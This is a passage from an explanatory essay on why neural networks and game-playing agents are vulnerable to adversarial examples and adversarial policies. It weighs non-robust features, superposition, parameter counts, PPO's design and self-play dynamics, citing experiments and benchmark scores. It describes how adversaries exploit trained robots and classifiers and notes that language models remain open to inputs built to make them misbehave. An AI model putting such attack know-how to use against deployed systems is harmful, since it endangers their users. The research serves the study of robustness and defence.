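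Ilyas and colleagues also used an adversarially trained network to build a set of pictures that kept mainly the features this network relied on. Classifiers trained on those pictures in the ordinary way were substantially resistant to attack. They infer that vulnerability does not come from a particular type of model or method of training. This is good evidence against blaming an algorithm, but it is also evidence against blaming networks, because ordinary networks became much more robust when only their data changed.

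Shared features would also explain why an attack on one network often works on another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the relabelled pictures. The architectures that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by attacks designed for the original network.

Not every adversarial example fits this account, as its proponents acknowledge. Preetum Nakkiran made some that contain no useful pattern for a new network to learn. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) also questions how useful the faint patterns are. It argues that if they were as useful as ordinary features, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone. The relabelling experiment shows only that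 networks can use them to classify.

### What robustness might cost

If fragile patterns are informative, a classifier that ignores them may be less accurate. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that this trade-off exists in a simple setting.

An invented example shows how this can arise. A classifier must assign each case to class +1 or class −1. It has one strong clue, a value of 1 or −1 that matches the class 95% of the time, and 1,000 weak clues, each equal to 0.1 times the class plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The average of the weak clues has the right sign 99.9% of the time, but an attacker who can shift every input by 0.2 can reverse that average and reduce accuracy to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong clue stays at 95% with or without the attack. No classifier can do better than 95% under attack,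 because the attacker can remove all the information in the weak clues.

This trade-off between accuracy and robustness may not apply to images. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measures how far apart the classes are in standard image datasets and proves that, if they are far enough apart, some classifier is both accurate and robust. It concludes that the trade-off is "not intrinsic" to image classification, which points to training methods as the cause. The measurements cover only the images in those datasets, so they can't rule out closer pairs elsewhere. Still, Tsipras and colleagues show only that the trade-off can exist, and the measurements suggest that it is avoidable on these images.

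Another possible cost is size. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider a model with P adjustable numbers that fits N training examples of dimension d. They measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant L, the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input. Their theorem states that L must be at least of the order of

√(N × d / P).

A model with about N parameters can fit N training examples, but then L, the most its output can change per unit change in its input, is at least about √d, where d is the number of input dimensions. To keep L near 1, the model needs about N × d parameters.

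Roughly, the argument is that a smooth function takes nearly the same value almost everywhere on data that satisfies isoperimetry. Any one smooth function therefore has a tiny chance, around exp(−Nd/L²), of matching N labels that vary at random. A family with P adjustable numbers contains about exp(P) noticeably different functions, so for one of them to fit, P must be at least about Nd/L², which rearranges to the formula. The theorem also assumes that the labels contain some noise, that the model fits the data more closely than the noise justifies, and that its weights are not enormous.

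Bubeck and Sellke estimate that a robust ImageNet classifier would need at least 10 to 100 billion parameters, when the largest networks trained for the purpose had up to about 1 billion. They call such estimates highly speculative, partly because they depend on a guess at the effective dimension of photographs. Their result also depends heavily on the isoperimetry assumption. According to *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), without that assumption the limit falls to the order of √(N/P) and no longer depends on the dimension. *The Price of Robustness* (2026), which extends the work from predicting numbers to classification, also stresses how much the original proof relies on the assumption.

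If the theorem applies to real images, it undermines the idea that networks are vulnerable by nature, since the problem would be that they are too small. But the theorem gives only the minimum size needed for robustness, and a network that meets it can still be vulnerable.

### Features that share the same space

Research from 2025 and 2026 looks for the cause inside the network. A layer with a few hundred units may have to represent thousands of concepts. Each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of the layer's activations, and there are too many for all the directions to be at right angles. This crowding is called superposition, and it means that activating one concept slightly activates others. If h is the layer's activity and vⱼ is the direction for concept j, the network's reading of that concept is

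vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ),

where aⱼ is the concept's true strength and the sum is interference. On normal inputs few concepts are active at once, so the interference stays small. An attacker can activate many together. If 100 others each overlap with the target by 0.1, raising each by 0.1 adds 1.0 to its reading. The arithmetic is the same as in the linear explanation, applied to concepts instead of pixels.

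Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained small models to represent 100 features with 20 units. They varied superposition, the packing of more features than units into a model, by changing how often features appeared. Vulnerability mostly rose with superposition, apart from one dip when the features formed opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition. Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition directly in ResNet18, a real image network, but they showed that more robust versions were easier to break down into separate features, which they take as an indirect sign of less superposition.

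Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, predicted attacks from the angles between feature directions. In small artificial models, the changes found by a standard attack pointed in almost the same direction as the predicted ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 would be a perfect match). When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. They then tested vision transformers whose final representation was forced through a narrow layer. With 2 dimensions for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the correlation between interference and the effects of attacks on the classes not directly involved was 0.89. With 10 dimensions it was only 0.16, yet attacks still succeeded. They conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, but that other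 things can cause it too.

If superposition were the main cause, adversarial training should reduce it. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) found that adversarial training reduced the number of features in use in small networks or on hard tasks. In large networks with easy tasks, it increased the number while making the network more robust. That increase contradicts the simple version of the hypothesis, though the arrangement of features may matter more than their number. Gorton and Lewis had already noticed that some of their models were more robust than their level of superposition would suggest.

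### How robust the best classifiers are now

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests classifiers with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks. In its main test, the attacks may change each colour value of a CIFAR-10 picture by up to 8/255, about 3% of the range. The best defended models classify a little over 70% of the pictures correctly. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, which follows only three of the models, gives 71.1% for the best one. *Auto-ART* (2026) took entries from the leaderboard in March 2026, including one model that scores 88.74% on ordinary pictures and 66.10% under attack, and another that scores 93.69% and 63.89%. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 defended models for this test, none from after 2024, so progress on the leaderboard may have slowed.

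So the weakness has shrunk a great deal but persists, even when networks only have to sort small images into ten classes. The scores also apply only to changes within the stated limit. Gilmer and colleagues cite earlier work in which a defended network failed on changes slightly larger than those it was trained to resist.

Language models also remain vulnerable to inputs designed to make them misbehave. Developers have made such inputs harder to find, but none has shown a defence that stops them all.

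### From pixels to bodies and stones

Some of these explanations carry over better than others to an adversary that can only move its body or place stones.

The adding-up argument still applies, in altered form. A humanoid adversary controls 24 of its victim's inputs, and its changes to them aren't limited to 0.01. If the weights average 0.1, changing each input by about 0.42 would shift the sum by 1.0, and limb movements may easily produce changes that large. However, the joints can't all move independently. A good policy should also respond to large changes in its opponent's posture, so a strong reaction to a raised leg may be sensible, while the same reaction to a tiny change in pixels is clearly a mistake. The argument is weaker still in Go, because a single stone can change which move is best.

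The geometric theorems do not apply to adversarial policies. They assume an attacker who can push an input in any direction, and in 24 dimensions they do not guarantee that an error lies within a short distance. Humanoids are more vulnerable than ants, which fits the idea that vulnerability grows with dimension, but the two bodies differ in too many other ways for the comparison to settle the question. Still, like the network that made no mistakes in 20 million tests, a policy can win almost all its ordinary games and have errors that a determined opponent can reach.

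The non-robust features explanation carries over best to adversarial policies because it doesn't require the change to the input to be small. It fits Gleave's guess that the robots had learned to rely on postures that normally predict an opponent's next move. In a game, though, the training data come from the opponents, so which features are useful depends on the opponents. The explanation therefore attributes the vulnerability more to self-play than to the network.

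Rock-paper-scissors has a trade-off much like the one between accuracy and robustness. Against an opponent who mostly plays rock, always playing paper scores higher on average than the unexploitable strategy, which is to choose each move at random with equal probability. Training that rewards beating familiar opponents can therefore favour an exploitable policy.

The theorem about size applies to a model that fits a fixed set of noisy labels, whereas a game-playing agent gathers its own experience. The theorem is therefore at most a reason to suspect small networks like the runner's.

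Superposition could occur in any network, including one that plays games. An opponent might create situations that activate combinations of concepts that never occur in normal play. But Gorton and Lewis, and Stevinson and colleagues, experimented on artificial models and image classifiers rather than game-playing networks. The robot results also count against a simple version of the idea, that unusual activations are enough to make a player lose, because random opponents caused them too but almost never beat the runners or wrestlers.

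## The case that PPO is to blame

Blaming the network means assuming that other training algorithms would produce the same weakness. The robot experiments can't support that assumption, because PPO trained all eleven victims. Training the same small networks with another update rule might have produced a runner that steps around an opponent lying on the ground.

Gleave and colleagues did not blame PPO in their paper, nor did Gleave in the interview with Filan. Huang and colleagues came closer in early 2017 by suggesting that some learning algorithms might produce policies more resistant to attack, but they were writing about altered screen images, months before PPO appeared. According to Rudolph and colleagues, many researchers make a related assumption, that PPO and similar methods fail in games with hidden information. The idea that PPO caused the robots' weakness is therefore mostly a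 possibility that the first experiments left open, and the best argument for it depends on how PPO works.

### How PPO changes a policy

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski et al., 2017) introduced PPO, a policy-gradient method. Such methods make an action more likely if it turned out better than expected and less likely if it turned out worse. PPO repeats four steps.

1. **Play.** The current policy plays for a set number of timesteps. The program records what the policy observed and did, the rewards, and how likely the policy was to choose each action.
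2. **Score each action.** A second function, usually also a neural network, predicts the future reward V(s) from each state s. The surprise at step t is δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), where rₜ is the reward and γ the discount. If the prediction rises from 0.50 to 0.60 with no immediate reward and γ = 0.99, the surprise is 0.594 − 0.50 = 0.094. The action's advantage estimate Âₜ adds later surprises with shrinking weights: Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …, where λ is a setting between 0 and 1.
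3. **Adjust the weights.** For each recorded action, let ρ be its probability under the new weights divided by its probability when the policy chose it. PPO changes the weights to increase the average of min(ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Â). The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of the range.
4. **Start again.** After several passes through the batch, PPO discards it and collects a new one with the updated policy.

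Suppose an action had a probability of 20% and an advantage of 1, and the new weights raise its probability to 30%. The ratio is 1.5. With ε = 0.2, clipping reduces it to 1.2, so the objective is the smaller of 1.5 and 1.2, which is 1.2. Raising the probability to 40% would leave the objective at 1.2. The gradient, which shows how to change the weights to increase the objective, is therefore zero for this action.

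Clipping still lets PPO reverse a change that made a bad action more likely. If the same action had an advantage of −1, the two products would be −1.5 and −1.2. The smaller is −1.5, so the gradient remains and pushes the probability back down. Clipping only removes the incentive to go too far with a change that looks good.

PPO has this limit because it uses each batch several times. If the policy changes too much during these updates, the recorded games no longer provide much information about it. Schulman and colleagues tested the limit on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best run got 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and −0.39 without a limit.

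PPO can also include an entropy bonus. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads probability across its actions. It is zero if the policy always picks the same action and highest if every action is equally likely. The bonus is the entropy multiplied by a chosen coefficient.

### What the hypothesis predicts

Each feature below could leave a weakness for an adversary to find. Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), mentioned in the last row, is PPO's predecessor. It limits the average change in the policy directly instead of clipping ratios.

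| Feature of PPO | Possible harm | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| It learns only from games that its current policy plays | The player never practises in situations that neither side currently creates | Algorithms that explore more widely produce sounder players |
| It discards each batch after a few passes | The player forgets how to handle old opponents | Algorithms that store and reuse old games produce sounder players |
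| It does not keep the policy random unless the developer adds a bonus | The player becomes predictable and stops exploring | A larger entropy bonus makes players harder to exploit |
| It clips the ratio | Small steps lead to the nearest passable strategy, however fragile | Players trained without clipping are less fragile |
| It relies on details of the code | Some detail makes the network overreact to unusual inputs | TRPO with the same details is just as weak, and PPO without them is sounder |

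The most direct test of the hypothesis is to attack victims trained without PPO. Research on PPO itself can show whether these mechanisms are real and whether other update rules share them.

### Narrow and short-lived experience

PPO is an on-policy algorithm, which means it learns from games played by its current policy. If a runner has learned to pass every blocker on the left, later batches will include few games in which it goes right. The network still produces some action in those situations, but training rarely corrects it.

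This limitation is real, but it explains little about the robots. A runner can't make its opponent lie down, however widely it explores, because only the blocker controls that. PPO might still be indirectly at fault, because it also trained the blocker, and a blocker that explored more might have discovered the trick. But the adversaries that did discover it also learned with PPO, using the same clip range and an entropy coefficient of 0.

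So PPO can find this exploit without an entropy bonus. The normal blocker may not have learned it because its opponent kept changing and its rewards favoured staying upright.

Other algorithms also learn from narrow experience. TRPO is on-policy, and although DQN can learn from games played by a different policy, most of its data usually come from its own recent play. Rudolph and colleagues used a DQN learner as part of neural fictitious self-play (NFSP). By default, that learner took a random action 6% of the time at the start of training and 0.1% at the end.

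There is better evidence that PPO-trained players forget. Gleave and colleagues retrained one copy of the runner against only the adversary and another against both the adversary and a normal blocker. The first learned to beat the adversary but forgot how to play a normal blocker. The second mostly kept its old skill, though the normal blocker's win rate against it rose from just under half to 57%. Both copies were trained with the same update rule, so the difference in forgetting came from the opponents they trained against.

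An algorithm that reuses old games might forget less, but the robots already kept playing old opponents during training. Bansal and colleagues also used very large batches of 409,600 timesteps, and PPO went through each batch six times for the runner and three times for the robots with LSTM networks. The DQN learner in Rudolph and colleagues' default settings stored only 200,000 timesteps, less than half of one such batch, so storing old games does not necessarily make an algorithm forget less.

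### Too little randomness

In a game with hidden information or simultaneous moves, a good player often has to randomise. PPO's main objective doesn't reward this. Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock 36% of the time, paper 33% and scissors 31%. Paper then earns 0.05 points a game on average, rock −0.02 and scissors −0.03. A learner without an entropy bonus does best by always playing paper, which makes it as exploitable as possible.

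With an entropy coefficient α, the best policy gives each move a probability proportional to exp(q/α), where q is the move's average payoff. At α = 0.01, the learner still plays paper 99.9% of the time. At α = 0.1, it plays paper 51% of the time, rock 26% and scissors 23%, and its exploitability falls from 1 to about 0.26.

Rudolph and colleagues tested whether this matters in larger games. They used Liar's Dice, in which players bluff about hidden dice, and four small board games. The board games were versions of tic-tac-toe and the connection game Hex, each with two sets of rules, in which players can't see each other's pieces. A player could face between about 6 million and 27 million information states (combinations of what the player has seen and done). A computer could still find an exact best response in under two minutes.

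They compared three ordinary policy-gradient methods with four methods designed for such games:

- PPO and two close relatives, Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG) and magnetic mirror descent (MMD), all used in plain self-play
- NFSP, in its original version
- PSRO (policy-space response oracles), which builds a pool of players by repeatedly training a best response to a mixture of the existing pool
- ESCHER, which tries to reduce the player's regret at not having chosen better actions
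- R-NaD, which changes the rewards to discourage the policy from moving too far from a reference policy

They tried 50 combinations of settings for each algorithm and game, with three random seeds per combination, for 5,250 runs in total. They then reran the best five combinations for each algorithm and game with ten new seeds, adding 1,750 runs. Each run lasted 10 million steps. The reruns help check whether the best combinations were really better, since a combination may rank first among 50 partly by luck.

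PPO, PPG and MMD did best overall and were roughly level with each other, which is evidence against the claim that PPO produces unusually exploitable players. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but usually did worse, and ESCHER was never competitive. With a typical combination of settings, PSRO, whose players learned by DQN, had an exploitability of 0.99 or 1.00 in the board games. An exploitability of 1 means that a best response wins every game. So training without PPO can also produce a player that loses almost every game to the right opponent.

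PPO's good result depended heavily on the entropy bonus. For the three policy-gradient methods together, exploitability was lowest with coefficients between 0.05 and 0.2, but the defaults in seven popular software libraries range from 0 to 0.01. Rudolph and colleagues suspect that PPO has a poor reputation in these games partly because researchers used settings suited to single-player tasks.

This is the best evidence for a PPO hypothesis, but it supports a narrower version. Bansal and colleagues used no entropy bonus for the robots, so the victims may have been vulnerable because of how their developers configured PPO. But PPG and MMD needed the same correction, so the problem isn't unique to PPO.

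The result may not carry over to the robots, either. Rudolph and colleagues did not test a coefficient of exactly 0, and a coefficient that suits a game worth one point may be far too small when a win is worth 1,000. More importantly, the same runner won easily when blindfolded, so the adversary was not winning by guessing the runner's next move. More randomness during training might still have helped the robots by exposing both players to more situations, but Rudolph and colleagues did not test that.

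Even the best methods were still far from an equilibrium. In a check of their code, Rudolph and colleagues' version of MMD had an exploitability of about 0.14 in one hidden tic-tac-toe game and 0.20 in one hidden Hex game. In a game without draws, 0.20 means that a best response wins 60% of the time. A conventional solver, which stores a separate strategy for every information state instead of using a neural network, reduced both figures to about 0.001 or less. PPO performed about as well as MMD, so the remaining exploitability probably came from something they shared, such as the network, self-play or the limited training time.

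Rudolph and colleagues warn against reading too much into the comparison. Four of the five games are similar, the researchers tested only one version of each specialised method, and early trials suggested that every algorithm would keep improving after 10 million steps. Their results still count against the idea that PPO's update rule is unusually bad, but they can't show that PPO is the safest choice in general.

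### Clipping and the details around it

Clipping, PPO's most distinctive feature, limits changes to the policy less strictly than its formula suggests. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) point out that every ratio starts at 1, so clipping doesn't affect the first adjustment after each new batch. One large adjustment can carry a ratio well past the limit. In the worked example, the gradient is zero at a ratio of 1.5, so that action's own term doesn't push the ratio back to 1.2. When Engstrom and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid, the largest ratios consistently exceeded the limit.

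They also listed nine details in the standard PPO code that the original paper barely mentioned or left out, such as rescaling rewards and limiting how far the value predictions can move. To separate the effects of these details from those of the update rule, Engstrom and colleagues trained PPO and TRPO with and without them. They also trained a version of PPO without clipping. The table gives average rewards in three walking tasks, with each average taken over at least 80 trained agents.

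| Training method | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without the details | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without the details | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO with tuned details but no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

The details generally mattered more than the choice between PPO and TRPO. Without clipping, PPO did about as well in two of the three tasks and somewhat worse in Walker2d. This seems to contradict Schulman and colleagues, whose unclipped version failed badly. The settings probably explain the difference, because the unclipped version's learning rate after tuning was five to eight times lower than standard PPO's, and smaller steps could have much of the same effect as clipping.

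Engstrom and colleagues measured rewards for robots acting alone, so their results do not show whether clipping or any other detail makes a player exploitable. But the results do make it harder to blame PPO as a single cause. A developer who replaces PPO with TRPO may also change several of these details, and any improvement in robustness could come from those changes.

The way standard PPO code rescales inputs may help explain the robots' failure. It gives each input an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the training data. Suppose an opponent's hip angle normally has a standard deviation of only 0.05 radians. An adversary that bends the hip 0.5 radians away from its average then produces an input of 10, far larger than almost anything the network has received before. Many versions of the code cap inputs at 10, but that cap would leave this input unchanged. This explanation is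 speculative because the robot experiments did not test it. Developers can also use the same rescaling with any policy-gradient method.

### Settling on a fragile policy

PPO might also be at fault more generally, if it tends to find policies that score well but break easily. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) studied this possibility for observation attacks in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*. They start from an earlier theoretical result that if an attacker can make only changes that would not alter the best action, some policy is best both in normal conditions and under attack. In principle, then, a robot can become robust without losing performance.

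But training may not find that policy. Policy-gradient methods make small improvements until no small change helps, and the result need not be the best policy. Li and colleagues argue that ordinary training tends to stop at policies that earn high rewards but are easy to attack. Training against the strongest attack can instead get stuck at a robust but mediocre policy, because it lowers the score of every fragile policy, including those on the way to better ones. In a toy problem with two states and two actions, the learner got stuck this way from about a third of starting points.

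Li and colleagues tested the argument on four simulated robots, each moving alone. Every version used PPO, so only the training objective changed. One version trained against the strongest attack, and another, BAR-PPO, combined ordinary training with a milder attack. They trained 17 agents with each method and tried six kinds of attack on the median agent. In the table, the first number is the average reward in normal conditions and the second is the average under the most damaging attack.

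| Robot | Ordinary PPO | PPO trained against the strongest attack | BAR-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 → 79 | 2,101 → 1,001 | 3,684 → 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 → 336 | 2,095 → 1,270 | 4,732 → 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 → −213 | 1,412 → 1,079 | 4,837 → 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 → −3,107 | 1,709 → 1,648 | 5,024 → 2,825 |

The results for ordinary PPO fit the hypothesis well. Policies trained with it lost over 90% of their reward under attack. Self-play can't explain this loss because the robots had no opponents. *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Wang, 2022) reports a similar result in three Atari games. Small targeted changes to the screen almost disabled agents trained with ordinary PPO, while random changes did little harm.

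But the robust versions of PPO are evidence against blaming the update rule. BAR-PPO kept most or all of its normal reward, and at worst it lost between about a third and two thirds of its reward under attack. Wang's PPO agents were also more robust after training under attack. PPO can therefore learn much more robust policies when the training objective rewards robustness.

These experiments tested observation attacks, so the results may not carry over to adversarial opponents. Ordinary PPO did worst on the walking ant, yet the sumo ants rarely lost to an adversary. The tasks differ, and an attacker who edits observations can falsify the ant's readings of its own body, which a sumo opponent can't do.

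Li and colleagues did not train the same robots with a different update rule, so their experiments can't show whether PPO is any worse than the alternatives. Their theory gives no reason to expect PPO to be worse, because the argument is about policy-gradient training in general. It doesn't depend on clipping, so it would also apply to TRPO.

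## The case that self-play is to blame

The robots' opponents had all learned alongside them. The runner faced a single blocker at many stages of its training, and that blocker's rewards favoured staying on its feet. On the self-play explanation, the runner fell because it had never trained against an opponent that wins by lying down. If so, training against different opponents might remove the weakness, but replacing PPO with another update rule would not.

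Developers use self-play because a copy of the learner is always an opponent of about the right strength. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) considers games in which the chance of winning depends only on the difference between the players' ratings. In such games, a learner that practises against a much weaker opponent already wins nearly every time, so a small improvement barely changes its results and gives it almost no signal to learn from. But self-play assumes that a player who beats its latest version has also improved against its earlier ones, which is not always true.

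### Blind spots that training partners share

If a Go program misjudges some rare position, a copy of it will too, so neither is likely to steer the game there to exploit the mistake. The runner and the blocker had separate networks, but Gleave told Filan that a pair can still share a blind spot, because neither gains by fixing a mistake that the other never exploits. An adversary that starts from random weights has not already trained alongside its victim in this way.

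*Territory Paint Wars* (Singh, 2026) reports an extreme case, in which two PPO agents competed to paint the most tiles on a 10 × 10 grid. After 8,000 games, one of them won 73.5% of its games against a player that moved at random. After 12,000 games it won only 21.6%, although its win rate against its training partner had stayed near 50%. Singh then replaced the partner with a random player in 20% of training games, leaving the network and PPO unchanged. Over ten runs, the agents won an average of 77.1% of their games against the random player.

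This is good evidence that a self-play win rate can hide a collapse, but weaker evidence for the fix. The collapse comes from a single run, and the repaired agents had practised against the same opponent used to test them, so the test doesn't show that they would cope with a new one. Input scaling also mattered. When Singh kept the random opponent but stopped rescaling the network's inputs, the agent won only 12.6% of its test games.

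Agents commonly practise against older versions of themselves as a precaution. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which describes OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2, reports that 20% of training games used past versions to avoid "strategy collapse". An agent may need only a narrow set of strategies to beat its latest version, so it forgets the rest. But the older versions are still earlier stages of the same agent. *BRExIt* (2022) reports that PPO agents trained this way consistently beat their earlier versions, but warns that they may have learned to exploit weaknesses in those versions that unrelated players might not have.

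How far back in training an agent's opponents are drawn from also matters, and the best choice differs between bodies. Using PPO throughout, Bansal and colleagues found that ant wrestlers did best when they practised against opponents from their whole history. They won 50% of games against ants trained with the other ways of choosing opponents, and some of the remaining games were draws. Humanoids trained against their whole history won only 35%, far less than those trained against the more recent half.

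The robots' blind spots were narrower than those of Singh's agents. Gleave and colleagues point out that the robots they attacked could beat a range of opponents, so their skill was not limited to playing their training partners. If shared blind spots explain the attacks, they must be confined to a small set of situations that an ordinary unfamiliar opponent would rarely create.

### Equilibria that small steps cannot leave

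Two policies are in a local equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing its policy slightly. Either player might still gain a great deal from a large change.

The normal blocker wins 47% of games, and the adversary, which lies in exactly the right position, wins 86%. Suppose a half-crouching blocker would win only 20%. Any small step from standing towards lying down would then make the blocker worse, so a learner that follows the reward would stay upright. The runner would never face a blocker lying in that position or learn to deal with one. Training can look finished in this case, with both win rates steady, even though the blocker could win far more often by lying down.

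The robots' behaviour fits this account. Extra training did not improve a normal opponent, but adversaries that started from random weights found much better responses to some victims. Gleave and colleagues conclude that these victims and their partners were not in a true Nash equilibrium. They expect the attack to work even on a pair in a local equilibrium, because random weights probably lie outside the region from which training leads back to normal play.

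The length of each training phase may matter too. In the interview with Filan, Gleave said the adversary trains against a frozen victim for 10 to 20 million timesteps, whereas self-play might change both players after something like 100,000. The adversary therefore has time to approach a best response, while a self-play agent can take only a small step towards a better response in each phase. Gleave suspects that many of these small steps just exploit some silly bug in the current opponent.

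PPO's update rule could still be partly responsible under this mechanism. Whether a policy is stuck depends on how the learner explores and how far it can move, so an algorithm that took larger steps might escape an equilibrium where PPO gets stuck. But PPO itself found the adversaries once the attackers changed the starting point and kept the opponent's policy fixed.

### When beating your past self is not progress

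In a transitive game, the assumption behind self-play holds. Balduzzi and colleagues write φ(v, w) for the result when agent v plays agent w, with positive values meaning that v wins. A game is transitive if there is a rating f such that

φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w).

Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In a purely transitive game, an agent that raises its skill rating does better against everyone. In a purely cyclic game, each agent's average result over all possible opponents is zero, so an agent can only get better against some opponents by getting worse against others.

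Rock-paper-scissors is a purely cyclic game. Suppose a learner starts with rock and in each round switches to the best response to its latest policy. The table shows seven rounds of this, with exploitability in points per game.

| Round | Current policy | Its exploitability | Average so far (rock / paper / scissors) | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1 | 100% / 0% / 0% | 1 |
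| 2 | Paper | 1 | 50% / 50% / 0% | 0.5 |
| 3 | Scissors | 1 | 33% / 33% / 33% | 0 |
| 4 | Rock | 1 | 50% / 25% / 25% | 0.25 |
| 5 | Paper | 1 | 40% / 40% / 20% | 0.2 |
| 6 | Scissors | 1 | 33% / 33% / 33% | 0 |
| 7 | Rock | 1 | 43% / 29% / 29% | 0.14 |

The learner beats its previous self in every round but never improves. The average of its policies does improve, and by round 100 it is exploitable by only 0.01. A developer could use this average by storing every policy and picking one at random before each game, but the newest policy on its own loses every game to the right opponent.

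Even the average is not always safe. If rock earns 2 points for beating scissors and the other wins still earn 1, the learner goes round the same cycle, so its average still settles at a third for each move. But the equilibrium is now 25% rock, 50% paper and 25% scissors, and always playing rock earns (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33 points a game, against the learner's average.

Fictitious play, an older method, fixes this by having the learner find a best response in each round to the average of all its past policies, instead of to the latest one. Rudolph and colleagues note that the exploitability of this average converges to zero, though this can take many rounds, and in a large game each round requires solving a whole reinforcement learning problem. The learner in both versions of the example is perfect and has no neural network, so only the choice of opponent explains the different results.

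The robots' training lay between the two methods. Each robot practised against random old versions of its opponent, roughly as fictitious play requires, but training changed its policy in small steps instead of finding a best response. Each victim was also a single trained policy, not an average over the history of its training.

Balduzzi and colleagues tested self-play in two highly cyclic games. In Colonel Blotto, each player divides 10 coins among three areas and wins an area by placing more coins there. The other game, differentiable Lotto, is a smooth variant of Blotto. They compared self-play with three methods that train against a growing population, and self-play did worst in both games when they judged it by its final agent. This comparison puts self-play at a disadvantage, since it pits one agent against a whole population. When they kept every agent self-play produced, it slightly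 beat two of the three other methods in Blotto but still came last in Lotto. Neither experiment used PPO. The Blotto agents learned with a different reinforcement learning algorithm, and the Lotto agents with simple gradient ascent.

### Why a new update rule may not help, and what regularisation changes

Real learners change their policies gradually, whereas the learner in the table kept jumping. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) proved in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* that a large family of gradual learners also fails to settle down. Each learner in the family follows the policy that maximizes its total payoff so far minus a penalty for extreme policies. Different penalties give different update rules, including versions of gradient descent and of multiplicative weights, which raises an action's probability in proportion to how well it has done.

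The proof covers two-player zero-sum games with an equilibrium in which both players use all their actions. If two such learners play each other and update continuously, their path from almost every starting point keeps returning close to where it began, whichever penalty each player uses.

In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, a player learning through self-play can circle the equilibrium forever without reaching it. Let r, p and s be the player's probabilities of rock, paper and scissors. When it plays a copy of itself, the expected payoffs of the three moves are s − p, r − s and p − r, which add up to zero. Under continuous multiplicative weights, this keeps the product r × p × s constant. A player who starts at 50%, 30% and 20% has a product of 0.03, so it never reaches the equilibrium, where the product is 1/27, or about 0.037.

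The theorem shows that replacing one reasonable update rule with another does not necessarily stop the cycling. But it does not cover PPO in a robot game, where a neural network replaces the table of probabilities and updates happen in discrete steps. Rudolph and colleagues report that with discrete steps, policy-gradient methods in plain self-play generally cycle, diverge or behave chaotically.

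A different kind of penalty can stop it. Magnetic mirror descent (MMD), one of the methods Rudolph and colleagues compared, chooses each new policy π to maximise

E[q(A)] − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, πₜ).

Here q(A) is the value of an action A drawn from π, KL measures how far apart two policies are, πₜ is the current policy, and η sets the step size. The middle term pulls the policy towards a fixed reference policy ρ, called the magnet, with strength α. Learners in Mertikopoulos and colleagues' family subtract their penalty once from a total payoff that can keep growing. MMD instead applies the magnet's pull at every update, which turns the circle into an inward spiral.

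With a fixed magnet and a constant pull, the policy settles slightly away from the true equilibrium. In the version of rock-paper-scissors where rock can earn 2 points, a magnet that plays each move equally often, with α = 0.1, produces a policy of about 27% rock, 50% paper and 23% scissors. This policy is exploitable by about 0.03 points a game, compared with 0.33 for the average of the best-response cycle. According to *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026), such methods eventually reach a true equilibrium if the magnet slowly follows the policy or the pull gradually weakens. This guarantee applies when the algorithm works with strategies for the whole game, but the same ideas have also performed well without the guarantee in the large board game Stratego. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024), in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games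 with Best-Iterate Convergence*, proved that the best policy found during self-play with a policy-gradient method approaches the equilibrium of the regularised game, although the last policy might not.

PPO's entropy bonus acts much like a magnet policy that plays every action equally often, so changing the learner's objective can reduce cycling while keeping self-play. The robots trained without this bonus, but adding it would not necessarily have taught the blocker to lie down, since it pulls the policy towards random movement.

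### Games shaped like spinning tops

Rock-paper-scissors may be a poor model for games of skill. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes a model with both skill and cycles, drawn as a spinning top. Height on the top represents general strength, and width represents how many strategies at that strength beat each other in cycles. The top is narrow at both ends and wide in the middle because there are few ways to play perfectly and few ways to lose to everyone.

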